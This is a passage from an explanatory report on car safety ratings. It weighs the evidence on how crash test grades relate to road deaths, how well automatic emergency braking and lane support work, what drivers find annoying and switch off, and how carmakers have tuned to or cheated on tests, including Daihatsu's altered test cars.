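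None of these studies made either comparison. Swiss Re didn't run Euro NCAP's standard tests alongside its own, so it couldn't measure a drop. Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 cars in 2025, and Palao and colleagues expect large-scale testing under the 2026 rules to reveal trends across many models. They see limited value for consumers in working out which part of a system caused a failure. But a rating body needs to know whether its tests are shaping the designs, even though a buyer is no safer if the weakness was accidental.

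There is fairly strong evidence that some high-scoring systems depend on the test conditions, but weaker evidence that their makers tuned them to the test. Palao's statement is the most direct evidence of tuning. He has seen far more results than Euro NCAP has published, but he gave no names or figures and was explaining why the rules had to change.

Perez and colleagues add a reason to take him seriously. They conclude that carmakers could meet most of the new requirements by recalibrating their software, which is usually a one-time cost, without paying for better sensors in every car. If so, some carmakers passed up a fairly cheap improvement while they had little to gain from it in the ratings.

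## Do better ratings mean fewer crashes and injuries on the road?

Drivers of cars with good crash test grades die less often than drivers of cars with poor ones, and cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it. Both findings come from real crashes, where carmakers can't prepare for a particular speed or dummy. But drivers choose their cars, so differences between drivers may explain some of these results. Far more evidence shows that AEB reduces crashes than that cars with high AEB scores crash less often than cars with low scores.

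### Crash test grades and driver deaths

Three studies have compared IIHS grades with driver deaths. Farmer (2005) examined the original moderate overlap test, Teoh and Lund (2011) the original side test, and Teoh and Monfort (2023) the driver's-side small overlap test. Schumacher and colleagues, who summarise the results, say these studies adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's weight. The table shows how much lower the risk of death was in better-rated vehicles than in poor-rated ones.

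| Test | Real crashes studied | Good | Acceptable | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side crashes | 70% | 64% | 49% |
| Small overlap | Frontal crashes | 12% | 11% | 5% |
| Moderate overlap | Head-on crashes between vehicles of the same type | 74% | – | – |
| Moderate overlap | All crashes between vehicles of the same type | 34% | – | – |

In the first two rows, the risk falls with each better grade, as it should if the tests measure real protection. The moderate overlap results are less certain. The true figure for head-on crashes could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 91%, and the 34% for all crashes could be due to chance.

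The 12% for the small overlap test is an average over every kind of frontal crash. IIHS had found that small overlap crashes made up nearly a quarter of the serious frontal crashes in well-rated cars. If the whole benefit came from small overlap crashes, a good grade would cut deaths in them by about half.

Nobody has published a similar study of the passenger's-side test. Schumacher and colleagues estimate a benefit of only 3% for belted front-row occupants, but that group includes drivers, who gain little from a stronger right side.

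Their total of 48,352 lives saved comes from applying this formula to each test and year:

lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

D is the number of deaths that year, and E is the fraction by which the death rate is lower in good-rated vehicles than in all others. G is the share of rated vehicles on the road that have a good rating, and G₀ is that share when the test began. Suppose 1,000 people die, E is 0.47 (the estimate for belted people in side crashes), and the good-rated share has risen from 20% to 90%. The formula then gives about 570 lives saved. If a quarter of the apparent benefit came from better drivers, E would be about 0.35 and the formula would give about 360, so the result depends heavily on whether E reflects only the effect of the car.

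### Is it the car or the driver?

Schumacher and colleagues found that people in vehicles rated below good wore seat belts less often. When they calculated the benefit separately for belted and unbelted people, their estimate of lives saved fell from 52,937 to 48,352. They did not adjust for age, sex or vehicle weight, but their results are mostly close to those of earlier studies that did.

Other driver habits are harder to control for. More than half of the estimated lives saved were those of unbelted people, and better moderate overlap grades appear to have cut deaths by 44% among the unbelted but only 19% among the belted. A stronger cabin can help someone without a belt, but the larger effect might also mean that unbelted drivers of poorly rated cars took more risks of other kinds, such as speeding.

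Schumacher and colleagues divided deaths by registered vehicles, so a model will also look safer if people drive it less. The small overlap study avoided this by dividing driver deaths by police-reported frontal crashes, as Cars.com's *IIHS Small Overlap Front Crash Test Makes Impact* explains. That accounts for differences in how often cars crash, but not in how fast they were going when they crashed.

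Lie and Tingvall (2002) and Kullgren and colleagues (2010) tried to account for speed in their studies of Euro NCAP's star ratings by looking at crashes between two cars. Each car pushes on the other with the same force, so the comparison partly controls for how violent the crash was. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, argue that this isn't enough, because the faster car may go on to hit something else, and a well-designed crumple zone can protect people in both cars, which would hide some of its benefit. They also present evidence that careful drivers' preference for safer cars still distorts such comparisons. Two-car studies leave out single-vehicle crashes, which made up 55% of fatal US crashes in 2017.

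Liu and colleagues used the boundaries between grades to separate the driver's effect on the risk of death from the car's. Crash tests produce exact measurements, such as how many centimetres a pillar moved, but buyers mostly see only the grade. The risk of death should change smoothly with the measurements. Cars just either side of a boundary are almost identical, so if the risk drops suddenly there, the likely reason is that cautious people chose the better grade. Liu and colleagues estimated these drops and removed them before calculating how well each car protects its driver.

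These problems don't make it likely that the ratings are worthless. The side test result is too large for driver habits to explain easily, and it remains large after adjustment, but a fairly small difference in driving could produce the 12% for the small overlap test. Some groups can also benefit less than average, as Wu found for people unlike the side impact dummy.

### Why a small car's frontal grade doesn't match a large car's

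Duong and Scott note that NHTSA tells buyers to compare overall scores only between vehicles of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds (113 kg) of each other. This is because frontal tests resemble a crash between cars of equal weight, since a car driven into a fixed barrier has to absorb only its own energy.

On the road, the lighter car comes off worse. Suppose a 1,400 kg car and a 2,100 kg car meet head-on, each at 64 km/h, and lock together. Momentum is conserved, so the wreck moves in the heavier car's direction at

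64 × (2,100 − 1,400) / (2,100 + 1,400) = 12.8 km/h

The heavier car has slowed by 51 km/h. The lighter one has gone from 64 km/h forwards to 12.8 km/h backwards, a change of 77 km/h. In a barrier test, ignoring rebound, each would have slowed by 64 km/h. The occupants of two cars with the same grade can therefore face very different risks when those cars hit each other. The problem mainly affects frontal tests. Liu and colleagues report that NHTSA and IIHS regard side and rollover results as comparable across weight classes.

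Weight also complicates studies of deaths. A heavy model may have a low death rate partly because the people in the other car suffer more of the harm. In Duong and Scott's data, models without an IIHS Top Safety Pick weighed about 300 pounds more on average than models with one, so ignoring weight could make the award look less valuable than it is.

Duong and Scott see a benefit in leaving weight out of the ratings, because including it would encourage people to buy heavier cars. They estimate that buyers would then value extra weight 10–12% more for every 1,000 pounds the average car on the road gained, and put the immediate cost in deaths at up to $215 million. Carmakers could also raise a rating that included weight just by building heavier cars.

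### Would an exact score work better than a grade?

Liu and colleagues also simulated which cars people would have bought if they had seen a continuous safety score instead of a few grades or stars. Most vehicles in NHTSA's scheme earn four or five stars, so the stars don't distinguish them well. The researchers combined the crash test measurements into a single estimate of the driver's risk of death, and used US sales from 2013 to 2017 to estimate how much buyers valued safety. In the simulation, the continuous score reduced deaths by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year.

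This is a simulation that assumes buyers would understand the new score and care about it as much as they care about grades. It also leaves open how carmakers would respond. Grades give a firm just below a boundary a strong reason to improve, but a firm just above it gains nothing by going further. A continuous score rewards every improvement a little, so some firms might try harder and others less. Liu and colleagues think carmakers would have to cut back a great deal to cancel the benefit.

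If IIHS's old side test had given exact scores, it might have revealed some of the differences between small SUVs before the harder test exposed them in 2021. Exact scores could also have encouraged carmakers to tune their cars more closely to that one crash, because every centimetre of pillar movement would have been worth points. Finer scores make better use of a test's measurements, but they don't make the test more representative of real crashes.

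### How much does AEB reduce crashes?

The largest studies of AEB on the road come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. The US government funds the partnership, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation analyzes the data. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, members make decisions by consensus, so carmakers have a say in what the partnership studies.

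PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers, model years 2015 to 2023. The researchers matched these vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. They knew which cars had AEB but not how far each had been driven, so they used a method called induced exposure.

Induced exposure uses a second kind of crash to estimate how much a group of cars is driven. AEB should help a car avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but it shouldn't affect how often other vehicles hit that car from behind. The number of cars struck from behind can therefore stand in for the mileage data the researchers lack. The figures below cover daylight crashes and are calculated from the counts in PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026).

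| | With AEB | Without AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that hit the vehicle in front | 80,600 | 312,600 |
| Cars that were hit from behind | 225,600 | 365,000 |
| First row divided by second | 0.36 | 0.86 |

Dividing 0.36 by 0.86 gives 0.42, so cars with AEB hit the vehicle in front about 58% less often than expected from their exposure. This raw figure is too high because cars with AEB are newer, and newer cars crash less anyway. After adjusting for model year, driver, road and weather, PARTS estimates a 49% reduction.

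The induced-exposure method would overstate AEB's benefit if AEB sometimes brakes so abruptly that the car behind can't stop, because cars with AEB would then be hit from behind more often. PARTS has checked the method against a separate estimate based on the vehicles' actual mileage. The mileage-based estimate was a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from induced exposure, so any such error is probably small.

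| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction, all model years | 2015–2017 models | 2021–2023 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 46% | 52% |
| With a moderate or worse injury | 55% | 49% | 59% |
| With a fatal or serious injury | 42% | 36% | 44% |

The improvement in newer models is statistically significant only for all crashes together. The benefit is smaller for the worst crashes, perhaps because many of these involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. Even so, AEB appears to prevent about two in five of these crashes or make them less severe.

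Benefits this large also confirm that AEB works well beyond the two speeds in IIHS's old test.

Systems that protect people outside the car have done much less. PARTS estimates that pedestrian AEB reduced crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%, with a plausible range of 4% to 13%. An earlier PARTS analysis, MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, found a 9% reduction. The latest models, from 2020 to 2023, seemed to do somewhat better than older ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

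Lane support has a small effect too. Cars that only warned the driver ran off the road about as often as cars with no lane support. Cars that also steered back into the lane ran off the road 5% less often, and had 9% fewer run-off-road crashes with a moderate or worse injury. PARTS couldn't tell whether drivers had switched any of these systems off.

### What happens in conditions the tests left out?

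If a system works well only in test conditions, it should help less on roads where conditions differ from the test. PARTS's 2026 counts allow the same calculation as above for different roads. These are raw figures, so the differences between rows matter more than the percentages.

| Condition | Raw reduction in front-to-rear crashes with AEB |
|---|---|
| Straight road | 58% |
| Curve | 43% |
| Dry surface | 58% |
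| Wet surface | 54% |
| Snow or slush | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 22% |
| Daylight | 58% |
| Dark, no street lighting | 49% |

In its adjusted analysis, PARTS also found smaller benefits on curves, in the dark and on roads that weren't dry. Euro NCAP's daytime tests use a dry track, so cars earn no points for how they perform on snow or ice.

Longer stopping distances can explain much of the smaller benefit on snow. A car at 60 km/h needs about 15 m to stop if it brakes at 9 m/s², but about 69 m if snow limits it to 2 m/s². To stop in time on snow, it would have to start braking more than four seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle, instead of just under one. Drivers would not tolerate a system that braked that early on every road, so carmakers would first need a reliable way to recognise a slippery surface. The smaller benefit on snow is therefore poor evidence that carmakers tune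 their systems to the test.

AEB also helps older drivers less. In an earlier analysis, PARTS estimated a reduction of 52% for drivers under 25 and 35% for those aged 75 and over. Older drivers may get into situations that AEB handles badly, such as another car cutting in, but PARTS calls that explanation speculative. A track test with a robot at the controls can't reveal such differences.

Darkness is a clearer example of a condition that the ratings left out and in which the systems failed on the road. Cicchino's *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022) compared cars with and without pedestrian AEB among models that offered it as an option. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to Cars.com's *Darkness a Blind Spot for Pedestrian Detection Systems*, and 30% fewer with injuries. The system made no difference at night on roads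 without street lights. About three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, according to IIHS.

Research from Sweden found similar results. Kullgren and Amin, in *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems for pedestrians*, found no reduction in the risk of hitting pedestrians or cyclists in darkness. In daylight and twilight, AEB that detects cyclists cut the risk of hitting one by 23%. The reduction for pedestrians was 18%, but it was not statistically significant.

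IIHS had rated pedestrian systems only in daylight when carmakers designed the systems in Cicchino's study. Neither the crash record nor the first night tests can show whether carmakers neglected night performance or their cameras worked poorly in the dark. Either way, a top rating in those years did not mean the car would react to a pedestrian on an unlit road.

Later models have improved on the track, where dozens now earn a good grade in a test that includes darkness, but it isn't clear whether they have also improved on the road. PARTS found no significant difference in pedestrian AEB's effectiveness between light and dark, but it had too few crashes to rule one out. Its crash records end in September 2023, so they contain very few cars that carmakers could have designed after IIHS began its night rating in 2022.

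PARTS's estimate of 8.5% is also much lower than Cicchino's 27%. One likely reason is that PARTS counted cyclists and people on scooters, whom some pedestrian systems were not built to detect. The two studies also covered different vehicles and made different adjustments, so the gap doesn't show that pedestrian AEB has become worse.

The 8.5% reduction is not the share of pedestrians that AEB brakes for. Most drivers already brake for most pedestrians they see, whereas nobody touches the brake pedal in a test, so the crashes that remain on the road tend to be the difficult ones. A car that slows from 50 to 20 km/h before hitting someone would also earn points in many tests, but on the road it is still recorded as a crash if the person is hurt. Even allowing for this, the road benefit is small, given that the best-rated cars use AEB to avoid the dummy in most test runs. Petersson and colleagues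 also conclude from earlier research that driver assistance has had a limited effect for pedestrians and cyclists, and suggest that simplified tests may not reflect how systems perform in traffic.

The benefits of front crash prevention carried over partly to motorcycles and larger trucks, which IIHS's test left out. In IIHS's study of rear-end crashes, which covered model years 2016 to 2020, the reduction in crashes with these vehicles was roughly three-quarters as large as the reduction in crashes with cars. A system that could recognise only the replica car in the test would have prevented almost no crashes with motorcycles.

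Many newer vehicles do well in IIHS's current test, which includes a motorcycle. But some of the vehicles rated poor in the February 2025 results barely slowed for the motorcycle or failed to warn in time, according to Auto Connected Car News' *More Vehicles Safer with Collision Mitigation at Higher Speeds* (2025).

### Do higher-rated AEB systems prevent more crashes?

All these figures compare cars that have AEB with cars that don't. A buyer choosing between two cars with AEB needs to know whether the one with the higher score will crash less, and there is much less evidence on that.

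*AEB Performance in the UK; A Decade of Development* (Sari, Brookes and Avery, 2017) came close to testing whether better ratings mean fewer crashes. The paper, from Thatcham Research, which tests cars for British insurers, presents scores in Euro NCAP's low-speed AEB test alongside insurance claims from 2009 to 2015. Systems that also worked at higher speeds or detected pedestrians generally scored better. In recent tests, systems that did both scored 100%, while the best yearly average for low-speed-only systems was 81%.

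To measure the effect on the road, Sari and colleagues counted claims per insured vehicle year, so two cars that were each insured for six months add up to one vehicle year. They compared four models that had AEB with similar models, adjusting for the driver's age and sex, mileage and year. The table shows the change in claims for damage to other people's property and for injuries to other people.

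| Model | AEB system | Damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo XC60 | Low speed only | −9% | −26% |
| Volvo V40 | Low speed only | −19% | −28% |
| Volkswagen Golf | Low and higher speeds | −24% | −20% |
| Nissan Qashqai | Low and higher speeds | −30% | −38% |

The two broader systems reduced damage claims more, as expected if the ratings are useful. But the margins of error for the V40 and the Golf overlap, and two models of each kind are too few to separate the effect of the AEB system from the effects of other differences between the cars.

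Injury claims show no such pattern. The paper's summary reports a 38% reduction for broader systems and 28% for low-speed ones, but 38% is the Qashqai's result alone. The Golf had the smallest reduction of the four. Its figure fell from 45% in an earlier study to 20% as more data came in, and the Qashqai's is based on even less data.

A comparison within one model avoids some of these problems. Volvo sold the V40 with low-speed AEB as standard and a broader system in an optional pack. Cars with the pack had repair costs about 9% lower on average. This is better evidence that the broader system helped, though the pack also included lane support, and buyers who paid for it may have driven differently.

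Sari and colleagues noted a "disparity" between results on the track and on the road. The newest cars scored close to 100% in the test, but AEB reduced claims by far less. Photographs of damaged cars suggested that off-centre crashes were one reason. In 48% of front-to-rear crashes the damage covered the car's full width, as in Euro NCAP's test at the time, but in 11% it covered less than a quarter. When the researchers tested a camera-and-radar system with only 40% of the car's width in line with the target, its performance fell by 40%. Euro NCAP has since added off-centre targets.

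These cars are now old, and the ratings have changed too much for the results to apply directly to new cars. IIHS's original AEB rating can't show whether better ratings mean fewer crashes among later models either, because by 2022 every car IIHS tested earned the top grade. Cars with the same grade can still perform differently on the road, and the improvement in PARTS's average from 46% to 52% suggests that some did.

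IIHS's harder test, introduced in 2024, separates cars much better, so it would be a fairer rating to check. PARTS has the most suitable data, but it pools good and bad systems and requires at least three carmakers in each vehicle segment so that nobody can identify one firm's results. It could keep that protection and still answer the question by grouping cars by IIHS rating instead of by maker. If good-rated cars had clearly fewer crashes than poor-rated cars with similar drivers, the rating would be measuring something that matters on the road.

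## Do ratings reward systems that drivers find annoying or misuse?

A driver who switches off automatic braking or lane support gets no protection from it, however many points the system earned. Neither the PARTS crash data nor track tests show how often drivers do this.

Driver assistance can fail by missing a real danger or by reacting when there is none, which is called a false positive. With the same sensors and software, engineers can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false positives. If testers stage only dangerous situations, they see only the misses, so a carmaker that wants points has a reason to choose the more sensitive setting.

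### Why most interventions can be needless

Suppose 100,000 cars each have 1,000 close encounters a year, such as passing a pedestrian who is waiting at the kerb. Of these 100 million encounters, 1,000 would end in a collision if the car did nothing. The table compares two settings of an imaginary braking system.

| | Less sensitive | More sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes in this share of real dangers | 95% | 99% |
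| Brakes in this share of harmless encounters | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Collisions prevented | 950 | 990 |
| Needless interventions | About 10,000 | About 20,000 |
| Needless share of all interventions | 91% | 95% |

The less sensitive system correctly does nothing in 99.99% of harmless encounters. But harmless encounters outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one, so about ten in eleven of its interventions are still needless.

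A test made up only of real dangers would favour the more sensitive system. On the road, that system would prevent 40 more collisions but intervene needlessly 10,000 more times. If just over 4% of drivers switched it off as a result, it would prevent fewer collisions than the less sensitive one.

In this example, a driver would experience needless braking only once every five or ten years. Warnings about speed, lanes and attention come far more often, and most complaints are about those.

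### What drivers complain about and switch off

In January 2025 the consumer group Which? surveyed more than 1,500 British car owners, and 54% said they turned off at least one of five assistance systems at least some of the time. Passingham's *Is technology ruining new cars?* gives the figures for each system: 46% for speed assistance, 42% for lane-keeping, 34% for AEB, 32% for attention monitoring and 30% for blind-spot monitoring. The survey doesn't show how much driving people do with these systems off.

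Half of the drivers who switched off lane-keeping did so because they found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Most of those who switched off speed assistance felt they didn't need it, and better engineering might not change that.

Speed assistance often gets the limit wrong, though. Passingham reports that some cars read unofficial 5 mph signs as 50, or a "3 t" weight limit as 30. Thatcham Research found that the MG ZS displayed the wrong limit one time in four (Hyde, 2026, *Speed limit warning fail*). Thompson (2024) reports that some Kia and Hyundai models beeped as soon as the driver exceeded the limit by 1 km/h, and sometimes misread school zone signs.

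Drivers also complain that lane support wrenches the wheel. ANCAP and Euro NCAP investigated this in *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems* (Deylen, Terrell and colleagues), using 655 tests of 28 vehicles from 2019 to 2024. They compared a Lexus NX, their example of a good system, with three cars that drivers had complained about: the MG4, the BYD Atto 3 and the Chery Omoda 5. When the cars drifted towards the edge of the road, these three typically turned the wheel further and faster than the Lexus did, and pushed their occupants sideways harder. In some of the vehicles that had drawn complaints, drivers also needed more than 3.5 newton-metres of torque at the wheel to override the system.

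ANCAP's rating had not captured any of this, because it scored only how far the car strayed past the lane edge. A little arithmetic shows why that matters. To stop a sideways drift at speed v within a distance d, a car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/2d. For a drift of 0.5 m/s:

- with 0.4 m to spare, 0.5² / (2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.31 m/s²
- with 0.2 m to spare, 0.5² / (2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63 m/s²

A system that steers early can do so gently, but it will also interfere with more drivers who moved over on purpose, perhaps to pass a cyclist. One that waits longer has to steer twice as hard, but it would have earned the same points.

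Deylen and colleagues matched their measurements to complaints they call subjective and anecdotal, and did not ask a panel of drivers to rate each car. They tried to reproduce complaints about winding roads by driving cars through an S-bend, but couldn't separate the system's steering from the driver's. The study is good evidence that systems differ in harshness, but weaker evidence of how much harshness drivers will tolerate.

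Drivers switching lane support off may partly explain why it has prevented so few crashes in PARTS's American data, though a British survey can't establish that. The potential benefit is large. Deylen and colleagues cite an estimate that lane support could prevent 22% of fatal crashes in which a car leaves its lane unintentionally. Such crashes account for 55% of road deaths in Australia.

Needless braking is rarer but more alarming, especially with another car close behind. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months that they had braked without reason at motorway speeds while driver assistance was on. That month it also began investigating needless emergency braking in Honda Accords and CR-Vs, an inquiry that covered about three million vehicles by April 2024. The Tesla complaints amount to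 roughly one for every 1,200 cars, but many drivers never complain and some complaints may be mistaken, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Neither case shows that the carmaker made its system more sensitive to earn a better rating.

In November 2026, Auto Express magazine compared the driver assistance in seven big-selling cars, and the main grievances were speed assistance and driver monitoring (Gibson, in *Car ADAS megatest*). The systems varied widely in quality. The Jaecoo and Leapmotor models came last, and Tesla also drew criticism, according to Walla's *הסינים וטסלה בתחתית* (2026). Reviewers' opinions are a reasonable measure of annoyance, but seven cars are too few to show whether highly rated systems are more irritating than others.

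### Did the points cause the nuisance?

Michiel van Ratingen of Euro NCAP blamed carmakers when Australian journalists asked him in 2023 about five-star cars with aggressive lane-keeping. He told WhichCar that Euro NCAP had tested whether systems worked when a crash was about to happen, and had assumed that no firm would sell one that upset its customers. Many firms instead used the test as a blueprint, he said, and "went for it just to get the points". He added that development times had shrunk to about two years, leaving less time to try systems on real roads. He also claimed that a two-hour drive would be enough to identify the worst cars (Newton, 2023, *“Rotten apple” car brands blamed for poor lane keeping systems*).

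ANCAP's chief executive, Carla Hoorweg, also says the fault lies in how carmakers calibrate their systems. In DRIVEN Car Guide's *Who's to blame for annoying safety tech?* she says a few people in the industry blame ANCAP to avoid difficult development work. She says ANCAP doesn't require beeping, and carmakers can use a visual signal or steering wheel vibration instead.

But when a journalist asked why an Audi's lane assistance came on at every start, the company's representative replied, "Because of the NCAP rating". *Electronic safety aids aren’t always as safe as they seem* reports that the car would have lost half a star if the system had been off by default. Euro NCAP awards only whole stars, so the half star isn't literal, but Passingham confirms that a car loses points if its lane-keeping isn't on by default.

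Jochen Haab, who manages road testing of driver assistance at Mercedes-Benz, told Thompson that "NCAP wants a little bit too much" from lane-keeping and speed-limit detection. He said this leads people to turn the systems off, "and then your benefit is gone". He also claimed that many rival systems brake for a child dressed like the test dummy but not for one in other clothes. He named no firms, and Mercedes gains if buyers believe that star ratings alone don't identify the best cars.

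European law accounts for part of the nuisance. Since July 2024 it has required new cars to have speed assistance, attention warnings, AEB and emergency lane-keeping, all switched on at the start of every journey. Richard Schram of Euro NCAP told Which? that the speed-warning beeps come from the European Commission's rules, and that he hopes someone will overturn them. Insurers also favour sensitive systems. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham said that his firm looks for the safest car to insure, not the one with the fewest false interventions, and that these goals often conflict.

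The ratings are most responsible for lane-keeping that comes on by default, since Euro NCAP awarded points for that setting. They gave carmakers a reason to fit lane support but not to make it harsh, and the Lexus shows that a gentler system was possible. Chery said it had addressed the Omoda 5's steering and MG released a software update for the MG4, so at least part of the problem was software that the makers could have tuned better before selling the cars.

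Euro NCAP acknowledges that its old scoring rewarded cars for having alerts without checking closely enough whether the alerts were relevant, according to *Euro NCAP modifie sa notation pour limiter les alertes sonores* (Delacroix, 2026).

### Points for being less annoying

Since 2026 Euro NCAP has awarded up to five points for how acceptable a car's lane support is to drivers, including two for smoothness. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2026) limits the torque needed to override the steering to 3.0 newton-metres, with an allowance of 0.5. The car must also meet either a standard for its path back into the lane or a limit on how fast the steering wheel turns, which rises from 20 degrees a second for a slow drift to 40 for a fast one.

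These limits address the faults that Deylen and colleagues measured, but they also give carmakers new numbers to aim for. A firm could tune its steering to need just under 3.5 newton-metres at the tested speeds and leave it harsher at other speeds. Euro NCAP says it expects the same behaviour at all speeds and may do spot checks.

The other three points are for linking lane support to the driver's state, as judged by a monitoring system. In principle, this eases the trade-off between misses and false positives. Suppose that drivers in the braking example are inattentive in 5% of harmless encounters but in 80% of those that would end in a collision. A car that used the sensitive setting only for inattentive drivers would prevent about 982 collisions, with 10,500 needless interventions. That is 32 of the 40 extra collisions it would prevent by using the sensitive setting for every driver, with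 500 extra needless interventions instead of 10,000.

This works only if the car detects attention correctly, and driver monitoring has false positives too. Mitsubishi and Ford revised their monitoring systems after customers found them too intrusive, Autocar NZ reported. In *ANCAP addresses irritating driver monitoring systems in updated rating criteria*, Sluys quotes ANCAP's guidance that a car "should leave you alone" when it detects that you are attentive.

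Euro NCAP now checks speed-limit displays by driving each car at least 2,000 km on public roads in three to five countries, with at least a tenth of the distance at night. The *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) gives two points if the display is right for more than 80% of the distance. It gives two more if the car correctly handles enough of the individual changes in limit, where the threshold is 80% less an allowance of 10%. Real roads have misleading signs that a test track lacks, but the standard is lenient, since a car could show the wrong limit for almost 400 of the 2,000 km and still earn the first two points. The protocol requires a visual warning when the driver exceeds the limit but does not require a beep.

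Hoorweg explained in Kavermann's *Tired of your car constantly beeping?* that ANCAP's engineers also judge, during their own road drives, how irritating the warnings are. A carmaker can't easily tune a car to an engineer's opinion, but two engineers may disagree about the same car.

Euro NCAP requires carmakers to provide evidence on false positives for strong emergency braking. This gives them a reason to count needless braking, which staged collisions cannot measure. The weakness is that the evidence comes from the company that wants the points.

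Emergency lane-keeping must still come on at every start to earn points, and a single press of a button must not turn it off. This protects drivers who would otherwise forget to switch it back on, but drivers with a bad system have to turn it off on every trip. Euro NCAP plans to mark down cars in 2029 if their alerts are too frequent or irrelevant.

### Partial automation and the driver's attention

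The danger of partial automation is that it works well enough for drivers to stop watching the road. A rating that rewarded only good steering and speed control could make this worse, so both IIHS and Euro NCAP assess how the car keeps the driver involved.

IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024. It assessed whether the car monitored the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly its warnings escalated and what it did if the driver didn't respond. It also checked whether the system could be used with the driver's seat belt unfastened or AEB switched off. Of 14 systems, IIHS rated none good, one acceptable (in the Lexus LS), two marginal and 11 poor, including both of Tesla's.

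Euro NCAP grades assisted driving on two scores. Assistance Competence combines how much the system helps with how well it informs, monitors and cooperates with the driver. Safety Backup covers what happens if the system fails, the driver stops responding or a collision is imminent. The table shows the 2025 results from Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, with the sum of the two scores in the last column.

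| Model | Grade | Assistance Competence | Safety Backup | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche Macan | Very good | 85% | 92% | 177 |
| Toyota bZ4X | Very good | 83% | 89% | 172 |
| Renault 5 | Very good | 73% | 92% | 165 |
| Kia EV3 | Very good | 74% | 88% | 162 |
| XPENG G9 | Good | 71% | 71% | 142 |
| Mazda CX-80 | Good | 62% | 79% | 141 |
| Volvo EX30 | Moderate | 62% | 72% | 134 |
| MG ZS | Moderate | 65% | 62% | 127 |
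| Tesla Model S | Moderate | 30% | 94% | 124 |

Euro NCAP gave Tesla a low score because the name "Autopilot" and the company's advertising suggest full automation. The steering also resists a driver who tries to override it, and the system then switches itself off, which discourages the driver from sharing the work. The low score had little to do with the car's ability to avoid a crash. But grades are based on the sum of the two scores, so an excellent backup can make up for a system that works poorly with its driver.

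IIHS and Euro NCAP can rate the same model very differently. IIHS rated the system in a Mercedes C-Class poor in March 2024. Seven months later, Euro NCAP graded the C-Class very good, praising how it pulls onto the hard shoulder and stops if the driver is unresponsive. The American and European versions may differ, but the two organisations also use different criteria. IIHS rates only the safeguards, while Euro NCAP also gives credit for capable assistance.

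Capable assistance deserves credit only if it makes driving safer. IIHS reported in July 2024 that studies of Nissan and BMW models had found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that AEB and similar systems already prevent. Its president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. The studies covered only two makers' early systems, and crash records don't usually show whether the driver was using the system. Delacroix says that well-calibrated adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, cut the risk of a motorway crash by 30–40% in some studies, but doesn't identify the studies.

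Euro NCAP's star rating now includes this kind of assistance anyway. Its 2026 protocol gives 40 points for vehicle assistance, including 15 for adaptive cruise control and five for steering assistance. Carmakers therefore have a new reason to fit partial automation, although no one has yet shown that it saves lives.

Monitoring the driver raises another Goodhart problem, because drivers can game the measure. Many cars have judged attention by whether the driver's hands put a slight turning force on the wheel. In a study IIHS reported in September 2024, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. The drivers soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they kept doing other things and looking away from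 the road. The sample is too small to represent all drivers, but it shows how people can satisfy a hand sensor without watching the road.

A camera aimed at the driver's eyes is harder to fool, and Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* says the highest ratings now require continuous eye and head tracking. But annoyed drivers can defeat a camera too. One Auto Express reviewer found the BYD Seal 6's monitoring so persistent that he covered the camera to stop it.

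## Have carmakers cheated on official tests?

Several carmakers have cheated on official tests. Some altered crash-test cars or invented results, and Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. Tuning automatic braking to a published test condition is different because it is legal and the tester still sees how the car really performs in that condition.

The best-documented cases involve tests required by law, not consumer ratings. Carmakers run many of the required tests themselves, which gives them plenty of opportunity to cheat. Toyota (2024) explained at a press conference that in Japan, an examiner can watch the test, or the carmaker can run it alone and submit the data. The carmaker can also submit suitable data from tests it ran while developing the car.

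### Daihatsu's altered test cars

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, admitted in April 2023 that it had cheated in side-impact tests of four models for overseas markets. Staff had cut notches into the back of the plastic door trim on the test cars, but not on the cars for sale, so that the trim would break without leaving sharp edges.

In May Daihatsu admitted a second case. The hybrid versions of the Daihatsu Rocky and Toyota Raize had to pass a pole side-impact test on each side. Daihatsu tested the left side in front of an examiner but had neither the time nor a spare car to test the right. It submitted results from an in-house test of the left side as if they came from the right. IIHS's small overlap crash tests had already shown how much the two sides of a car can differ.

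A few days before this second admission, Daihatsu had appointed two lawyers and a former transport ministry official to investigate. This third-party committee identified 174 more irregularities, according to the summary of its *Investigation Report* (2023).

| Type of cheating | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the car or equipment | 28 | A timer, not the car's own sensors, fired the side airbags |
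| Putting false information in the application | 143 | Staff reported a passenger headrest's result as the driver's |
| Manipulating the original data | 3 | Staff swapped a dummy's head readings for those from a rehearsal |

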